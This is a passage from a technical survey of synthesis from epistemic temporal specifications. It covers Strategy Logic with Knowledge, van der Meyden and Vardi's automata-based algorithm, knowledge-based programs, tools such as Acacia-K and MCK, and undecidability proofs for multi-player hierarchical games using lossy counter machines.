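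SLK therefore tests uniformity at the group binding, when every player has a strategy and χ is complete. This is why the binding has to cover all the players at once. It also has to record which kind of quantifier introduced each strategy, since the two kinds need different rules:

- If "there is" introduced the strategy, it must be uniform, and the rest of the formula must hold.
- If "for all" introduced it, the rest of the formula must hold provided that the strategy is uniform.

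The notation for this puts each player and variable in brackets, written ⟨a, s⟩ if "there is" introduces the strategy and [a, s] if "for all" introduces it. A group binding holds if some strategy in square brackets is not uniform, or if every strategy in angle brackets is uniform and the formula after the binding holds. In the sentences about player 1's knowledge, both bindings have square brackets. In the sentence about player 2, s₂ has angle brackets and s₁ has square ones.

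Neither rule would work for both quantifiers. If every strategy had to be uniform, a sentence beginning with "for all s₁" would be false because some functions from histories to actions are not uniform. If uniformity were only ever a condition, a sentence beginning with "there is s₂" would be true because any non-uniform s₂ would satisfy it.

Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025), in *Strategy Logic, Imperfect Information, and Hyperproperties*, arrive at the same two rules by translating Strategy Logic with imperfect information into a logic whose quantifiers range over all strategies, uniform or not, and whose formulas can compare several plays. The translation expresses uniformity as a formula requiring a player's strategy to choose the same action in two plays for as long as they look the same to her. It adds this formula with "and" after "there is x", and as the premise of an implication after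 "for all x". The formula can go directly after each quantifier because this is the ordinary kind of uniformity, which depends on x alone.

### What this asks of the player

The copying strategy is a function whose input includes player 1's hidden coin. Player 2 cannot see the coin, so he has to deduce it from s₁. A program that plays this strategy must therefore receive s₁ as well as player 2's own observations.

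In matching pennies the deduction takes one step. In a longer game, a player would have to go through all the histories that fit her observations and rule out those in which someone in A_a departs from his strategy, and the number of such histories can grow with every round. If the strategies she knows are finite-state programs, she can instead keep a list of the possible combinations of position and program states, and update it after each observation. The list stays bounded because there are only finitely many combinations. But SLK's strategies are arbitrary functions on histories, and the logic assumes that the player can make the deduction even when no program could.

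In distributed synthesis, this burden falls on the designer. Suppose that the designer chooses strategies for a whole team and that each member knows the strategies of exactly the team, and not that of the environment. Let C be the set of histories consistent with those strategies. For any member a whose strategy σ is uniform in SLK's weaker sense, there is a strategy σ′ that is uniform in the ordinary sense and does the same job:

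1. After a history ρ, check whether any history in C looks the same to a as ρ. If so, σ′ prescribes what σ prescribes there. If not, σ′ prescribes some fixed action.
2. Several histories in C may look like ρ, but σ prescribes the same action after all of them, because it is uniform in the weaker sense. So σ′ is well defined. It depends only on what a has observed, which makes it uniform in the ordinary sense.
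3. σ and σ′ agree on every history in C. Replacing σ by σ′ therefore leaves C unchanged, along with the outcomes and everything the members know.

The team can thus play ordinary uniform strategies, and its members can act without ruling out any histories during the game. Knowing each other's strategies changes what the members of such a team know, and hence whether they satisfy a specification with K in it, but it does not let them produce any new plays. Player 2 gains more because his strategy has to work against every s₁ and he knows which one he faces. A designer who put the environment into A_a would give the team the same advantage. The team's strategies could then respond to choices of the environment that no player has observed, and their guarantee would hold only if the environment really did disclose its strategy in advance.

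### Strategies that change during play

In SLK, no binding can appear inside a temporal operator, so every player keeps the same strategy from the start. Checking SLK sentences is still undecidable under hierarchical information, but it is decidable when all actions are public.

The restriction avoids the earlier question of what a player knows when a strategy changes. The answer would matter more in SLK because of how it relates histories. In the valve example, a player who assumed that her present strategy had been in use from the start ruled out the real history and so "knew" something false. Under SLK's definitions, the real history would not be related to any history, so she would "know" every statement, true or false. Uniformity would also not restrict what she does there, so her strategy could depend on the position of a valve she cannot see.

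The paper leaves for future work the extension to full Strategy Logic, where players can change strategies. Sierra Miranda and Studer do not face this question because their language has no strategy quantifiers or bindings, so a single assignment holds for the whole game.

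## Synthesis for a single player

When the designer controls only one player, there is only one strategy to know, that player's own. Van der Meyden and Vardi solved synthesis from epistemic temporal specifications for this case in 1998. The full version of their paper, from 2013, adds complete proofs and allows specifications about alternative futures. Their algorithm decides whether the player can satisfy a specification and, if she can, constructs a finite-state program that does so.

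### The problem

An *environment* E consists of:

- a finite set of positions, some of them initial
- for each position s, a nonempty set P_e(s) of actions that the environment may take there
- a function τ that gives the next position for each position and each pair of actions, one by the player and one by the environment
- a function O that gives what the player sees at each position
- a labelling with basic facts.

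A *protocol* P maps every nonempty sequence of observations to a nonempty set of actions, any of which the player may take. Protocols are uniform because they depend only on her observations. The *system* that P generates, R(P, E), is the set of plays s₀s₁s₂… in which s₀ is initial and each step from s_m to s_{m+1} results from an action in P_e(s_m) and an action in P(O(s₀)…O(s_m)). P *realises* a specification ψ if ψ holds at the start of every play in R(P, E).

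K ranges only over the plays in R(P, E), which, as noted earlier, makes this the informed reading.

### A switch with a faulty light

Van der Meyden and Vardi illustrate the definitions with a switch and a light that is supposed to show whether the switch is on. The light is always dark when the switch is off, but it is faulty and may also be dark when the switch is on. This leaves three positions: (on, lit), (on, dark) and (off, dark). In each round the player either toggles the switch, which always works, or does nothing. If she does nothing while the switch is on, an unreliable timer may turn it off. The environment controls the timer and the light, and the player sees only the light. The specification is that she always knows whether the switch is on: "always (K on or K not on)".

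If the switch is on at the start, the player can realise the specification by toggling in every round. The switch then changes position every round, whether or not the timer also acts, so it is on when she has made an odd number of observations and off when she has made an even number. She can therefore work out its position by counting. Counting requires a clock, because a player who noticed only changes in the light could lose count while it stayed dark.

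She also has to know what she did in each round. Suppose the light is dark at the start and still dark one round later. If she toggled, the switch is now off. But the same observations fit a history in which she did nothing, the timer did not act and the switch is still on. Her protocol rules out this second history. Under the uninformed reading it remains possible, since neither the positions nor the observations record her action, and no protocol realises the specification. Remembering her own actions would be enough, as shown earlier.

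Other solutions exist besides toggling every time. She must toggle whenever the switch is on, because otherwise the timer might or might not turn it off while the light is dark. Once the switch is off, she can leave it alone, since the timer never turns it on. But the protocol must specify whether she toggles it or leaves it alone, because if it allowed both, she would not know afterwards which she had done.

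If all three positions can be initial, the specification is unrealisable. When the light is dark at the start, the switch may be on or off, and the player has not yet acted. The specification remains unrealisable even if she only has to find out *eventually*. As long as the light stays dark, toggling swaps the two possibilities and doing nothing preserves both, since a switch that is on may stay on.

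### A tree that records what the player knows

Earlier synthesis algorithms represent a strategy as an infinite tree. Each node is a sequence of observations, with one child for each possible next observation, and is labeled with the action the player takes after that sequence. The algorithms then use an automaton to find a tree whose plays all satisfy the specification. The action labels are not enough to evaluate K, which depends on all the plays that share the same observations. Van der Meyden and Vardi therefore add the player's knowledge to the labels and have the automaton check that the added knowledge is correct.

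Each node v in these trees is labelled with P(v), the set of actions allowed after v, and a *knowledge set* W(v) of pairs (X, s). Here s is a position the game may have reached, and X, called an *atom*, marks each subformula of ψ as true or false. The atom is needed because a subformula may concern the future, which the position does not determine. One position can therefore occur with several atoms, corresponding to different futures. K φ counts as true at v if every atom in W(v) marks φ as true.

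For the player who always toggles, her knowledge set after one dark observation contains only (on, dark), with an atom that marks "on" and "K on" as true. After two dark observations, it contains only (off, dark). After a dark observation and then a lit one, it is empty, because her protocol never produces that sequence.

A tree with arbitrary labels could contain any falsehood. A tree is *acceptable* if it meets the following conditions.

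| Condition | Requirement | What it secures |
|---|---|---|
| Real | After the first observation, every pair has an initial position and an atom that marks ψ as true | ψ holds at the start of every play |
| Init | Every initial position appears in the set for the observation it produces | No possible start is missing |
| Obs | All positions in a set match the latest observation | The player uses what she sees |
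| Pred | Every position in a set after the first observation follows from one in the parent's set by an action that P allows there | The sets contain no unreachable positions |
| Succ | Every position that can follow in this way appears in the right child's set | The sets omit no reachable positions |
| ∃sound, ∃comp | An atom marks "some continuation satisfies φ" as true exactly when the set contains the same position with an atom that marks φ as true | Statements about alternative futures are correct |
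| Ksound | For every pair (X, s), some play from s that follows P makes true exactly the subformulas that X marks as true | The sets contain no imaginary futures |
| Kcomp | For every play from a position in the set that follows P, the set contains the matching pair | The sets omit no possible futures |

The informed reading enters through Pred and Succ, which use only the actions in P(v). If they used every action available to the player, the positions in W(v) would be those that an uninformed player considers possible.

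By the main theorem, a protocol realising ψ exists if and only if an acceptable tree exists. Given a protocol that realises ψ, we obtain an acceptable tree by labelling each sequence of observations with all the pairs (X, s) that occur after it in R(P, E). These labels are correct by definition, so they meet all the conditions.

In the other direction, the sets P(v) in an acceptable tree form a protocol. Induction on the subformulas of ψ shows that evaluating a subformula with the help of the labels gives the same answer as evaluating it in R(P, E). The difficult case is K φ:

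1. Take any pair in W(v). By Ksound, it describes a play from that position onwards. Pred allows us to trace the position back, step by step, to an initial one. The result is a complete play in R(P, E) that looks the same to the player, so every possibility in the label is real.
2. Take any play in R(P, E) that produces the observations in v. By Init and Succ, its position is in W(v), and by Kcomp, so is a pair with the right atom. Every real possibility is therefore in the label.

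Real then guarantees that ψ holds at the start of every play.

### From the tree to a program

A *tree automaton* is a finite-state machine that reads an infinite labelled tree from the root downwards. It sends copies of itself along the branches and accepts or rejects the tree according to which states recur forever. The algorithm constructs one that accepts exactly the acceptable trees:

1. Most of the conditions concern a single label or compare a node with its children. To check them, an automaton has to remember at most the allowed actions and the set of possible positions.
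2. For Ksound, the automaton chooses a play for each pair and checks it against the atom. It uses the standard translation of LTL into automata on infinite sequences and treats each subformula K θ as a basic fact, whose value it reads from the label.
3. For Kcomp, it is easier to recognise a violation, which is a single play without a matching pair. The algorithm constructs an automaton for violations and then complements it. It uses *alternating* automata, which can both choose between moves and require several copies to succeed, so complementing means swapping "and" with "or" and reversing the acceptance condition.
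4. The algorithm turns the alternating automata into nondeterministic ones, which only choose, and combines them all into one automaton.
5. It tests whether this automaton accepts any tree. If not, ψ is unrealisable. If it does, the test returns an accepted tree that a finite machine can generate. Deleting the knowledge sets leaves a finite-state protocol.

Let n be the size of the environment and k the length of ψ. An atom assigns a truth value to each subformula, so there are about 2^k atoms and n·2^k pairs. A knowledge set is any set of these pairs, so there are 2^(n·2^k) knowledge sets. The formula contributes two exponentials, one for the ways a single play can turn out and another for the sets of plays that the player may consider possible. The final automaton has 2^N states, where N = n·2^O(k), and an acceptance condition with N parts. Testing whether it accepts any tree takes time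 2^O(N²), which is exponential in a polynomial in n and doubly exponential in k. Van der Meyden and Vardi give the bound as 2^O(n) · 2^(2^O(k)), although n and 2^O(k) appear in the same exponent in their proof.

Pnueli and Rosner had already shown that synthesis from temporal formulas without K is 2EXPTIME-hard, even if the player sees everything. Every algorithm therefore needs time doubly exponential in the size of the formula in the worst case, and partial observation and knowledge operators do not raise this worst-case complexity.

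### What the finite program itself knows

The algorithm returns a program with finitely many states, even though a player with perfect recall needs ever more memory to store her growing record of observations. This is possible because the specification describes what someone would know if she followed the program and also kept the full record. The program's own states may contain much less information.

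The player who always toggles can be a program with a single state. Van der Meyden and Vardi define a second operator, K^A, for what a program A knows from its present state alone. K^A φ holds if φ is true at every point of every play in the system at which A is in that state. A one-state program is always in the same state, so K^A on would require the switch to be on at all times. Because the program toggles the switch, K^A on and K^A (not on) are both always false, although the program realises the specification for K.

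The difference does not matter if the designer cares only about behaviour. For example, the specification may require a robot with a noisy position sensor to stop as soon as it knows that it is inside a goal region. A finite program can stop the robot at the right moment without representing the knowledge that justifies stopping. The difference matters when the system must also output what it knows. Van der Meyden and Vardi give the example of a nuclear reactor controller that must know when radiation is at a critical level so that it can inform the operator.

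To make the program's states contain the required knowledge, the designer can have the program say what it knows. She first lists the knowledge formulas to preserve, including any K-formulas nested inside them. She then extends the program's actions, so that each one also asserts some of the formulas on the list. The environment records the latest assertions but does not react to them. Finally, she adds a requirement to the specification for each formula K φ on the list:

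always (K φ ↔ next "the player has just said K φ")

Here K describes what a player with perfect recall would know. If a program meets the requirement and two sequences of observations lead it to the same state, it makes the same assertions after both. Since these assertions are correct and complete, the program's state determines which of the listed formulas such a player would know.

A one-state program cannot meet this requirement in the switch example, because it would always assert the same thing. Two states are enough if the program changes state with every observation, asserts "K on" in one state and "K not on" in the other, and toggles in both. After synthesis, the designer can delete the assertions and keep the two states.

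This method finds only programs whose states match perfect recall, but a specification written with K^A may have other solutions. If the switch is on at the start, a player with perfect recall knows it, so no protocol realises "always not K on". The one-state program satisfies "always not K^A on", because its only state retains no information about the switch. Van der Meyden and Vardi left open whether an algorithm can decide if a finite program exists for a given specification of this kind.

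### Programs with knowledge in their conditions

Designers of distributed systems often describe a program by what a player should do given what she knows. Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi formalised such descriptions as *knowledge-based programs*. A knowledge-based program is a list of rules "if φⱼ, do aⱼ", where each condition φⱼ concerns the player's own knowledge. She applies the rules in every round.

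Huang and van der Meyden (2016), in *The complexity of approximations for epistemic synthesis*, give the example of a robot that starts at position 0 on a track and tries to move right, although each move may leave it where it is. The rule is to halt once it knows that it has reached position 2 or beyond. How the robot implements this rule depends on its position sensor. If the sensor is exact, the robot can halt when the reading is 2. If the reading may be wrong by one, it should halt when the reading is 3, 4 or 5. Higher readings never occur, because the robot will have halted by position 4.

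What the player knows depends on which plays are possible, which depends on what the program makes her do. A protocol P *implements* a knowledge-based program if, at every point of R(P, E), the actions that P allows are exactly those whose conditions are true there. Because of this circularity, a program may have one implementation, several or none.

Suppose a lamp is off, and a player who can see it may either wait or press a button that turns it on permanently. Consider the program "if you know that the lamp will eventually be on, press; otherwise wait". Always pressing implements it, because she then knows that the lamp will come on. Always waiting also implements it, because the lamp then never comes on.

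If we swap the two actions, the program has no implementation. Under a protocol that never turns the lamp on, she never knows that it is about to come on, so the program requires her to press. Under a protocol that turns it on in some round, she knows just beforehand that it is about to come on, so the program requires her to wait.

This problem comes from conditions about the future. If the conditions contain no temporal operators and the players always know the time, the implementation is unique, as Huang and van der Meyden (2013) recall in *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics*. A player's knowledge of the present in round m depends only on which actions were possible in earlier rounds, so the program determines the protocol one round at a time.

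For a single player, implementing a knowledge-based program is a case of the synthesis problem. First the designer writes the latest action into the positions, so that "she has just done a" is a basic fact. Van der Meyden and Vardi then show that a protocol implements the program if and only if it realises the specification that, for every rule j and at every point of every play,

φⱼ ↔ some continuation of the present history has her do aⱼ next

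The right-hand side means that the protocol allows aⱼ, so the specification language needs an operator for alternative futures. The algorithm therefore finds an implementation if one exists and otherwise reports that there is none.

### Later algorithms

The automata in this procedure are difficult to implement. The worst step is the conversion of alternating automata into nondeterministic ones, which relies on constructions similar to Safra's method for making automata deterministic. Bozianu, Dima and Filiot (2014), in *Safraless Synthesis for Epistemic Temporal Specifications*, avoid this step for specifications in which every K is positive:

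1. Replace each subformula K γ by a new basic fact k_γ, starting with the innermost. The player's actions now include a choice of which of these facts to declare true.
2. Keep track of the set of positions that she considers possible. Whenever she declares k_γ, start extra copies of the automaton that check γ on every play she considers possible.
3. The result is an automaton that accepts a strategy if every branch of its run visits certain "bad" states only finitely often. Limit the number of these visits to b. Finding a strategy then becomes a game in which the player only has to avoid exceeding b.
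4. Solve the game for a small b, and increase b until a strategy appears.

Restricting K to positive positions makes step 2 possible. If the player fails to declare something she knows, a positive specification only becomes harder to satisfy, so the automaton never has to verify that she does not know something. A strategy that succeeds with more possible positions and fewer remaining visits also succeeds with fewer positions and more visits. This gives knowledge sets and bounds a natural order, so the algorithm stores only the extreme cases.

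A tool called Acacia-K implements the method and was run on a laptop. For the switch, it found the strategy of toggling once and then doing nothing. It was also tried on a game with three hidden coins. The player names a coin, the environment turns it over, and she learns how many coins now show heads. She must at some point get all three to show heads, and they must never all show tails. When two coins show heads at the start, the tool's strategy is to name a coin and, if this does not produce three heads, name it again to turn it back and then try another. The remaining rows are for a puzzle about prisoners.

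| Problem | States of the automaton | States of the strategy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 31 | 3 | 0.2 s |
| Three coins | 79 | 10 | 3.9 s |
| 3 prisoners | 144 | 12 | 1.9 s |
| 4 prisoners | 447 | 16 | 13.2 s |
| 5 prisoners | 1,310 | 20 | 553 s |
| 6 prisoners | 3,633 | none found | timed out |

The strategies are small, but the running time grows steeply with the number of prisoners. The tool usually finds a strategy with a small b, but to prove that none exists it would have to search up to a theoretical bound that is far too large to reach in practice.

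For some goals, synthesis is no harder than checking a single fixed protocol. Huang and van der Meyden (2012), in *Synthesizing Strategies for Epistemic Goals by Epistemic Model Checking*, consider a player who must find out whether an unchanging fact α is true. They assume that her observations reveal her latest action and that, if α is true, her actions determine what she sees. For example, a team of pursuers, treated as one player, might search a map to find out whether anyone is hiding there. Here α is "nobody is hiding", and if it is true, the pursuers see only the results of their own moves.

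The method lets the player act arbitrarily and looks for one play in which she comes to know α. Her strategy is to repeat the actions from that play. If α is true, she sees what she saw in that play and comes to know α. If α is false, her observations must differ, since otherwise she could not have known α in that play, and she learns from the difference that α is false. Because her observations reveal her actions, knowing her protocol would not let her exclude any further histories, so what she learns while acting arbitrarily she also knows when she follows the strategy. Existing software for checking protocols can do the search, and if it tries short plays first, it finds the quickest possible strategy.

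Another approach eliminates K before synthesis begins. Under the informed reading, a specification with K is a *hyperproperty*, a requirement on a set of plays that cannot be checked one play at a time. *Model Checking Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2021) describes how to replace K with quantifiers over plays and an extra basic fact that marks where the player has the knowledge. The result is a formula in the logic HyperQPTL. In *Realizing ω-regular Hyperproperties* (2021), Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues identify fragments of this logic for which realisability is decidable and add support for the logic to an existing synthesis tool, BoSy.

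Control engineers have studied related problems. *Controller Synthesis for Unknown-Mode Linear Systems with an Epistemic variant of LTL* deals with a system whose equations of motion come from a known finite list, but the controller does not know which ones apply. The paper uses optimisation to construct controllers and tests them on a drone whose task depends on its own state of health, which it has to discover in flight. *On Prediction-Based Properties of Discrete-Event Systems* (2025) studies how to construct supervisors, which restrict what a system may do, so that requirements on what an observer can predict are met. Estimating the system's present position is not enough, because its future depends on the supervisor, which the designer has yet to construct. Van der Meyden and Vardi use the atoms in their trees to overcome the same difficulty.

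For specifications without K, earlier methods for partially observed games with temporal goals on finite plays handled the player's uncertainty in a separate step. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) explores combining this step with building the automaton and solving the game.

Tools for knowledge-based programs already handle several players. The 2013 paper on symbolic synthesis extends MCK, a program that checks protocols against epistemic temporal specifications, to construct implementations as well. The extension covers terminating programs whose conditions contain no temporal operators. *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (Alpturer, Huang and van der Meyden, 2025) applies MCK to Byzantine agreement, in which players with different initial preferences must settle on one of them even though some players may be faulty.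 When all non-faulty players must decide at the same moment, they can do so as soon as it is common knowledge among them that somebody initially preferred a particular value.

The designer chooses which messages the players exchange, and MCK computes how early they can decide. In several published protocols, the players decided later than they could have with the same messages, and for small numbers of players MCK constructed optimal replacements. Having several players does not make the problem undecidable here, because the program fixes what each player does in every round. An epistemic temporal specification can leave those choices open, and a synthesis algorithm then has to search for strategies that jointly satisfy the specification.

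## Why synthesis for several players is undecidable when strategies are known

Synthesis for teams of two or more players is already undecidable for specifications without K, where the two readings of knowledge agree. Restricting who sees what makes it decidable, but adding K under the informed reading makes it undecidable again, even in very simple hierarchical games.

### Two players with different views

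Peterson and Reif (1979), in *Multiple-person alternation*, studied team games of incomplete information as a model of computation. Reif and Peterson (1981) recall in *Decision Algorithms for Multiplayer Games of Incomplete Information* that this work showed three-player games can be undecidable even when constant memory is enough to compute the possible moves. Pnueli and Rosner (1990), in *Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize*, considered networks of processors with LTL specifications, and their results imply that synthesis is undecidable for two processors. According to *Games with a Weak Adversary*, the problem is undecidable even for two partially informed players who only have to reach a good position or avoid bad ones.

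The proof for LTL relies on the fact that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine M, started on an empty tape, runs forever. It constructs from M a specification that two players can satisfy exactly when M runs forever.

Each player receives a private signal from the environment, which is "wait" for some number of rounds and then "go" forever. A player does nothing during the waiting rounds. After that, the player writes out a configuration of M (the contents of its tape, its state and the position of its head), one symbol per round. The specification has three requirements:

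- A player who receives "go" from the start writes M's initial configuration.
- If both players receive their first "go" in the same round, they write the same configuration.
- If player 2 receives it one round after player 1, he writes the configuration that M reaches one step after hers.

Let vᵢ be what player 1 writes after i waiting rounds, and wᵢ what player 2 writes. Player 1 cannot see player 2's signal, so vᵢ has to be right whether player 2 starts in the same round or one round later. Hence wᵢ = vᵢ, and wᵢ₊₁ is the successor of vᵢ, so the sequence v₀, v₁, v₂, … must be M's computation. If M runs forever, the players succeed by writing its i-th configuration after i waiting rounds. If M halts, some vᵢ has no successor, so no strategies work.

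LTL can express the third requirement because one step of M changes the tape only near the head. Each new symbol depends only on the old symbol in the same place and its two neighbours. Since player 2 starts one round late, he writes his i-th symbol while player 1 writes her (i+1)-th, so the formula only has to compare three consecutive rounds.

The argument fails if player 2 can also see player 1's signal. Player 1 can then write the initial configuration every time. Player 2 writes the same configuration if they start together, and its successor if player 2 starts one round later. This satisfies the specification whether or not M halts, as long as M makes at least one step. Reif and Peterson state that hierarchy is the exact boundary of decidability, since for every non-hierarchical way of distributing the rights to see parts of the position, some game with exactly those rights is undecidable.

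### Choosing strategies along the hierarchy

For hierarchical games, van der Meyden and Wilke (2005), in *Synthesis of Distributed Systems from Knowledge-Based Specifications*, proved that synthesis from LTL specifications is decidable for any number of players. They adapted Pnueli and Rosner's method for pipelines, in which each processor passes its output to the next. Suppose that there are two players and a sees at least as much as b. The procedure is as follows:

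1. Let a choose both players' actions. A strategy is then a tree whose nodes are sequences of a's observations, with a pair of actions at each node. Construct a tree automaton that accepts such a tree if every play that follows it satisfies the specification.
2. Eliminate a. Construct a second automaton that reads trees over b's observations, with only b's actions at the nodes. It accepts a tree t_b if there is some strategy t_a for a such that the first automaton accepts the two combined.
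3. Test whether the second automaton accepts any tree. If it does, use that tree as b's strategy, and then find a strategy for a that goes with it.

With more players, each repetition of step 2 eliminates the best-informed player who remains. The designer then fixes the strategies in the opposite order, starting with the least-informed player. The trees t_a and t_b can be combined because a's observations determine b's. When neither player's observations determine the other's, no tree over one player's observations can hold both strategies.

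In the version of the shown-bit game where b guesses the bit, the first automaton also accepts trees in which b's guess depends directly on the bit, which he cannot see. Step 2 rules these out. The second automaton accepts "repeat the digit", because a can be truthful, and "guess the opposite of the digit", because a can lie. It rejects "always guess 1", because no strategy for a makes it win.

Step 2 is the difficult one. For a given t_b, van der Meyden and Wilke define a game between a Responder and a Challenger. In each round, Responder picks a transition of the first automaton in which b takes the action that t_b prescribes. Challenger then picks a's next observation, which also determines b's. Responder wins if her transitions form an accepting run. Each of her winning strategies prescribes an action for a after every sequence of a's observations, so it corresponds to a strategy for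 a that goes with t_b.

By a theorem about such games, if Responder can win, she can do so with bounded memory whose size does not depend on t_b. Finite labels on the nodes of t_b can therefore describe her strategy, even though a's observations are more detailed than b's. The second automaton guesses and checks these labels.

In the games of Reif and Peterson, the time needed is polynomial in the number of positions if the whole team sees everything, exponential if one group of players sees less, and doubly exponential if there are two such groups at different levels. Each further level adds another exponential. Peterson, Reif and Azhar (2001) give matching lower bounds in *Lower bounds for multiplayer noncooperative games of incomplete information*. Problems like this are called *nonelementary*, because no fixed number of exponentials is enough for every team.

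### A conjecture and its refutation

In an earlier version of their paper on single-player synthesis, van der Meyden and Vardi conjectured that hierarchical games would remain decidable when specifications contain knowledge operators. Van der Meyden and Wilke disproved this by showing that synthesis from LTL specifications with knowledge operators is undecidable for two players, one of whom sees the whole position while the other sees nothing. It remains undecidable if the blind player's strategy is given in advance and the only knowledge operator in the specification is the blind player's.

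In that last case the designer has to find only one strategy, for a player who sees everything. Without K, this would be ordinary synthesis with complete information. If K referred to the knowledge of the player who acts, the single-player algorithm would solve it. The problem is undecidable because K refers to the knowledge of another player, who knows the acting player's strategy and draws conclusions from it.

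### Counting with histories

The proof uses *lossy counter machines*. Such a machine has finitely many states and several registers, each holding a natural number. One kind of command adds 1 to a register and moves to a new state. The other kind moves to one state if a register is zero, and otherwise subtracts 1 from it and moves to another state. The machine is lossy because any register may lose some of its value at any step. In 2003, Richard Mayr published a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether there is a number n such that the machine can run forever when its last register starts at n and the others at 0. Van der Meyden and Wilke start from this theorem and add a forbidden state that the run must avoid. The problem remains undecidable with this addition.

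Player a sees everything and player b is blind. After m rounds, b considers possible every m-round history that the two strategies can produce. The proof uses this set of histories as the machine's memory. The value of register j is the number of histories that end in a position cⱼ, and one further history ends in a position that represents the machine's state.

The game starts in a position called "spawn". In each round that b skips, the environment can either keep the game in spawn or move it to a position called "stable", where it stays until b plays "start". Each skipped round therefore adds one history that ends in stable. When b plays "start", the history in spawn leads to the machine's initial state q₀, and those in stable become units of the last register. Since b sees nothing, he starts in the same round in every history, and n is the number of rounds he has skipped. The next table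 shows a one-register machine that tests its register after b has skipped twice. The table leaves out histories that the game has discarded.

| Round | What happens | Where the histories end | Register |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The game begins | spawn | – |
| 1 | b skips | spawn, stable | – |
| 2 | b skips | spawn, stable, stable | – |
| 3 | b starts | q₀, c, c | 2 |
| 4 | a chooses the test command | test, c, c | 2 |
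| 5 | a reports "not zero" and gives up one c | q₁, d, c | 1 |
| 6 | The history in d is discarded | q₁, c | 1 |

Player a simulates the machine. In the history that represents its state, she chooses the next command and reports the results of tests. In each history that ends in c, she decides whether to keep it or send it to d, from which the game discards it one round later. She sees and remembers everything, so she can tell the two histories that end in c apart, because one reached "stable" a round before the other. She can therefore keep one and send the other to d. For a command that adds 1, the environment again has two options. One leads to the machine's next state and the other to cⱼ, so the register gains a history.

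The specification makes sure that a simulates the machine honestly. Write L_b φ for "not K_b not φ", which means that b considers φ possible. There are three requirements:

- *Eventually L_b q₀.* The simulation begins at some point.
- *Always K_b not f.* The machine never enters its forbidden state f.
- *Every test is correct.* For a test of register j that leads to q₁ if the register is not zero and to q₂ if it is, the formula is: always (test → ((K_b not cⱼ → next L_b q₂) and (L_b cⱼ → next (L_b q₁ and L_b dⱼ)))).

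Because b considers every history of the current length possible, "K_b not cⱼ" means that no such history ends in cⱼ, so the register is zero. "L_b dⱼ" means that a has just given up at least one unit. A knowledge operator can distinguish giving up no units from giving up some, but it cannot express that a gave up exactly one, and nothing stops her from giving up units at other times. The proof therefore needs a machine with leaky registers.

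The players can satisfy the specification if and only if, for some n, the machine has an infinite lossy run that avoids f. An algorithm for synthesis would therefore decide whether such a run exists, which is undecidable. For the version in which b's strategy is given, van der Meyden and Wilke let a choose when the simulation starts and use K_b to check that she starts it in the same round in every history. They leave the details to the reader.

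The proof depends on the informed reading, because an uninformed b would consider every history that the rules allow, whatever a did, and her choices could not change the count.

### Where the hierarchical procedure breaks down

The reduction shows that no algorithm solves this synthesis problem. It also suggests why the procedure for LTL cannot simply be extended, although the explanation that follows is not part of the proof.

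The problem is in step 1. Each copy of the first automaton follows one branch of the tree and so checks one play, which is enough for a temporal specification. But to evaluate K_b p, a copy would need information about all the other histories that look the same to b, and these lie on other branches. Which of these histories count depends on the actions in the tree, and therefore on the strategies that the procedure is supposed to find. So the truth of K_b p cannot be worked out beforehand and written into the positions as a basic fact.

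With a single player, all histories that look alike to her share a node, and van der Meyden and Vardi could describe them with a finite knowledge set. This works because her strategy prescribes the same actions after all of them, so two that end in the same position have the same possible futures and can share an entry in the set.

In the reduction, histories that look alike to b would also share a node. But a can treat two of these histories differently even if they end in the same position, as she does with the two that end in c. So a label would have to list the histories separately, and there is no limit to how many there may be.

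If the strategies are given as finite-state programs, this difficulty disappears, because there are only finitely many combinations of position and program states. According to *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, checking a finite system against LTL with knowledge operators under perfect recall is decidable but nonelementary. The complexity comes from repeatedly forming sets of possibilities. Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano analysed it more precisely in 2019, in terms of how deeply knowledge operators alternate. A designer can therefore test any proposed team of finite-state programs. However, no algorithm can compute a limit on the size of the programs worth testing, because testing every team within that limit would then decide the synthesis problem.

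### When every K is positive

Van der Meyden and Wilke also found a large class of specifications for which the conjecture holds. If every K is positive, synthesis in hierarchical games is decidable under the informed reading. They prove this by translating the game and the specification into a game with an LTL specification:

1. Extend each player's actions so that in every round she also declares which of her own K-subformulas are true. The positions record the declarations, but nobody observes them.
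2. In the specification, replace each outermost K_i φ by "next, the position records that i declared K_i φ".
3. Add the requirement that whenever a player declares K_i φ, φ is true. If φ itself contains knowledge operators, replace them as in step 2.

The new specification can be checked one play at a time, yet it guarantees that players know what they declare. A player's declarations depend only on her observations, so if she declares K_i φ in one history, she declares it in every history that looks the same to her. The added requirement must hold in all plays that the strategies can produce, so φ is true in all the histories that she considers possible under the informed reading, and K_i φ holds. Conversely, if strategies satisfy the original specification, the players can satisfy the new one by declaring exactly what they know.

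Players need not declare everything they know, as in the later method of Bozianu and colleagues. This does no harm as long as every K is positive. With a negated K, a player could pretend not to know φ by not declaring it. To prevent this, the specification would have to guarantee that φ is false in some other history that looks the same to her, but an LTL formula cannot refer to another play. The reduction from counter machines relies on such statements, for example "L_b dⱼ", which asserts that a certain history exists.

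The specification "eventually (K_b p or K_b not p)" in the shown-bit game is positive. After the translation, b must eventually declare that he knows the bit is 1 or that he knows it is 0, and the bit must have that value, which makes this the guessing game again. Player b can declare K_b p on seeing a 1 only if a never shows a 1 when the bit is 0. The translation does not change what the players observe, so the game remains hierarchical and the automata can solve it.

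Van der Meyden and Wilke apply this result to computer security. Suppose one user, High, can see everything that another user, Low, sees, plus some information that is supposed to stay secret. If the system has an unintended channel, High and Low may be able to collude, for example because Low has planted a malicious program on High's side. The designer wants to know whether High and Low can ensure that Low learns whether a secret fact p is true. This means asking whether they can realise "eventually (K_Low p or K_Low not p)", which has only positive operators, so an algorithm can decide the question.

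The property is similar to deducibility on strategies, an older security notion, but stronger. Deducibility on strategies requires only that Low, a passive observer, learn the secret in some play, whereas here the two players must succeed in every play. The secrecy specification from the shown-bit game, "always (not K_b p and not K_b not p)", contains negated knowledge operators, so the theorem does not apply to it.

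### What follows for Strategy Logic with Knowledge

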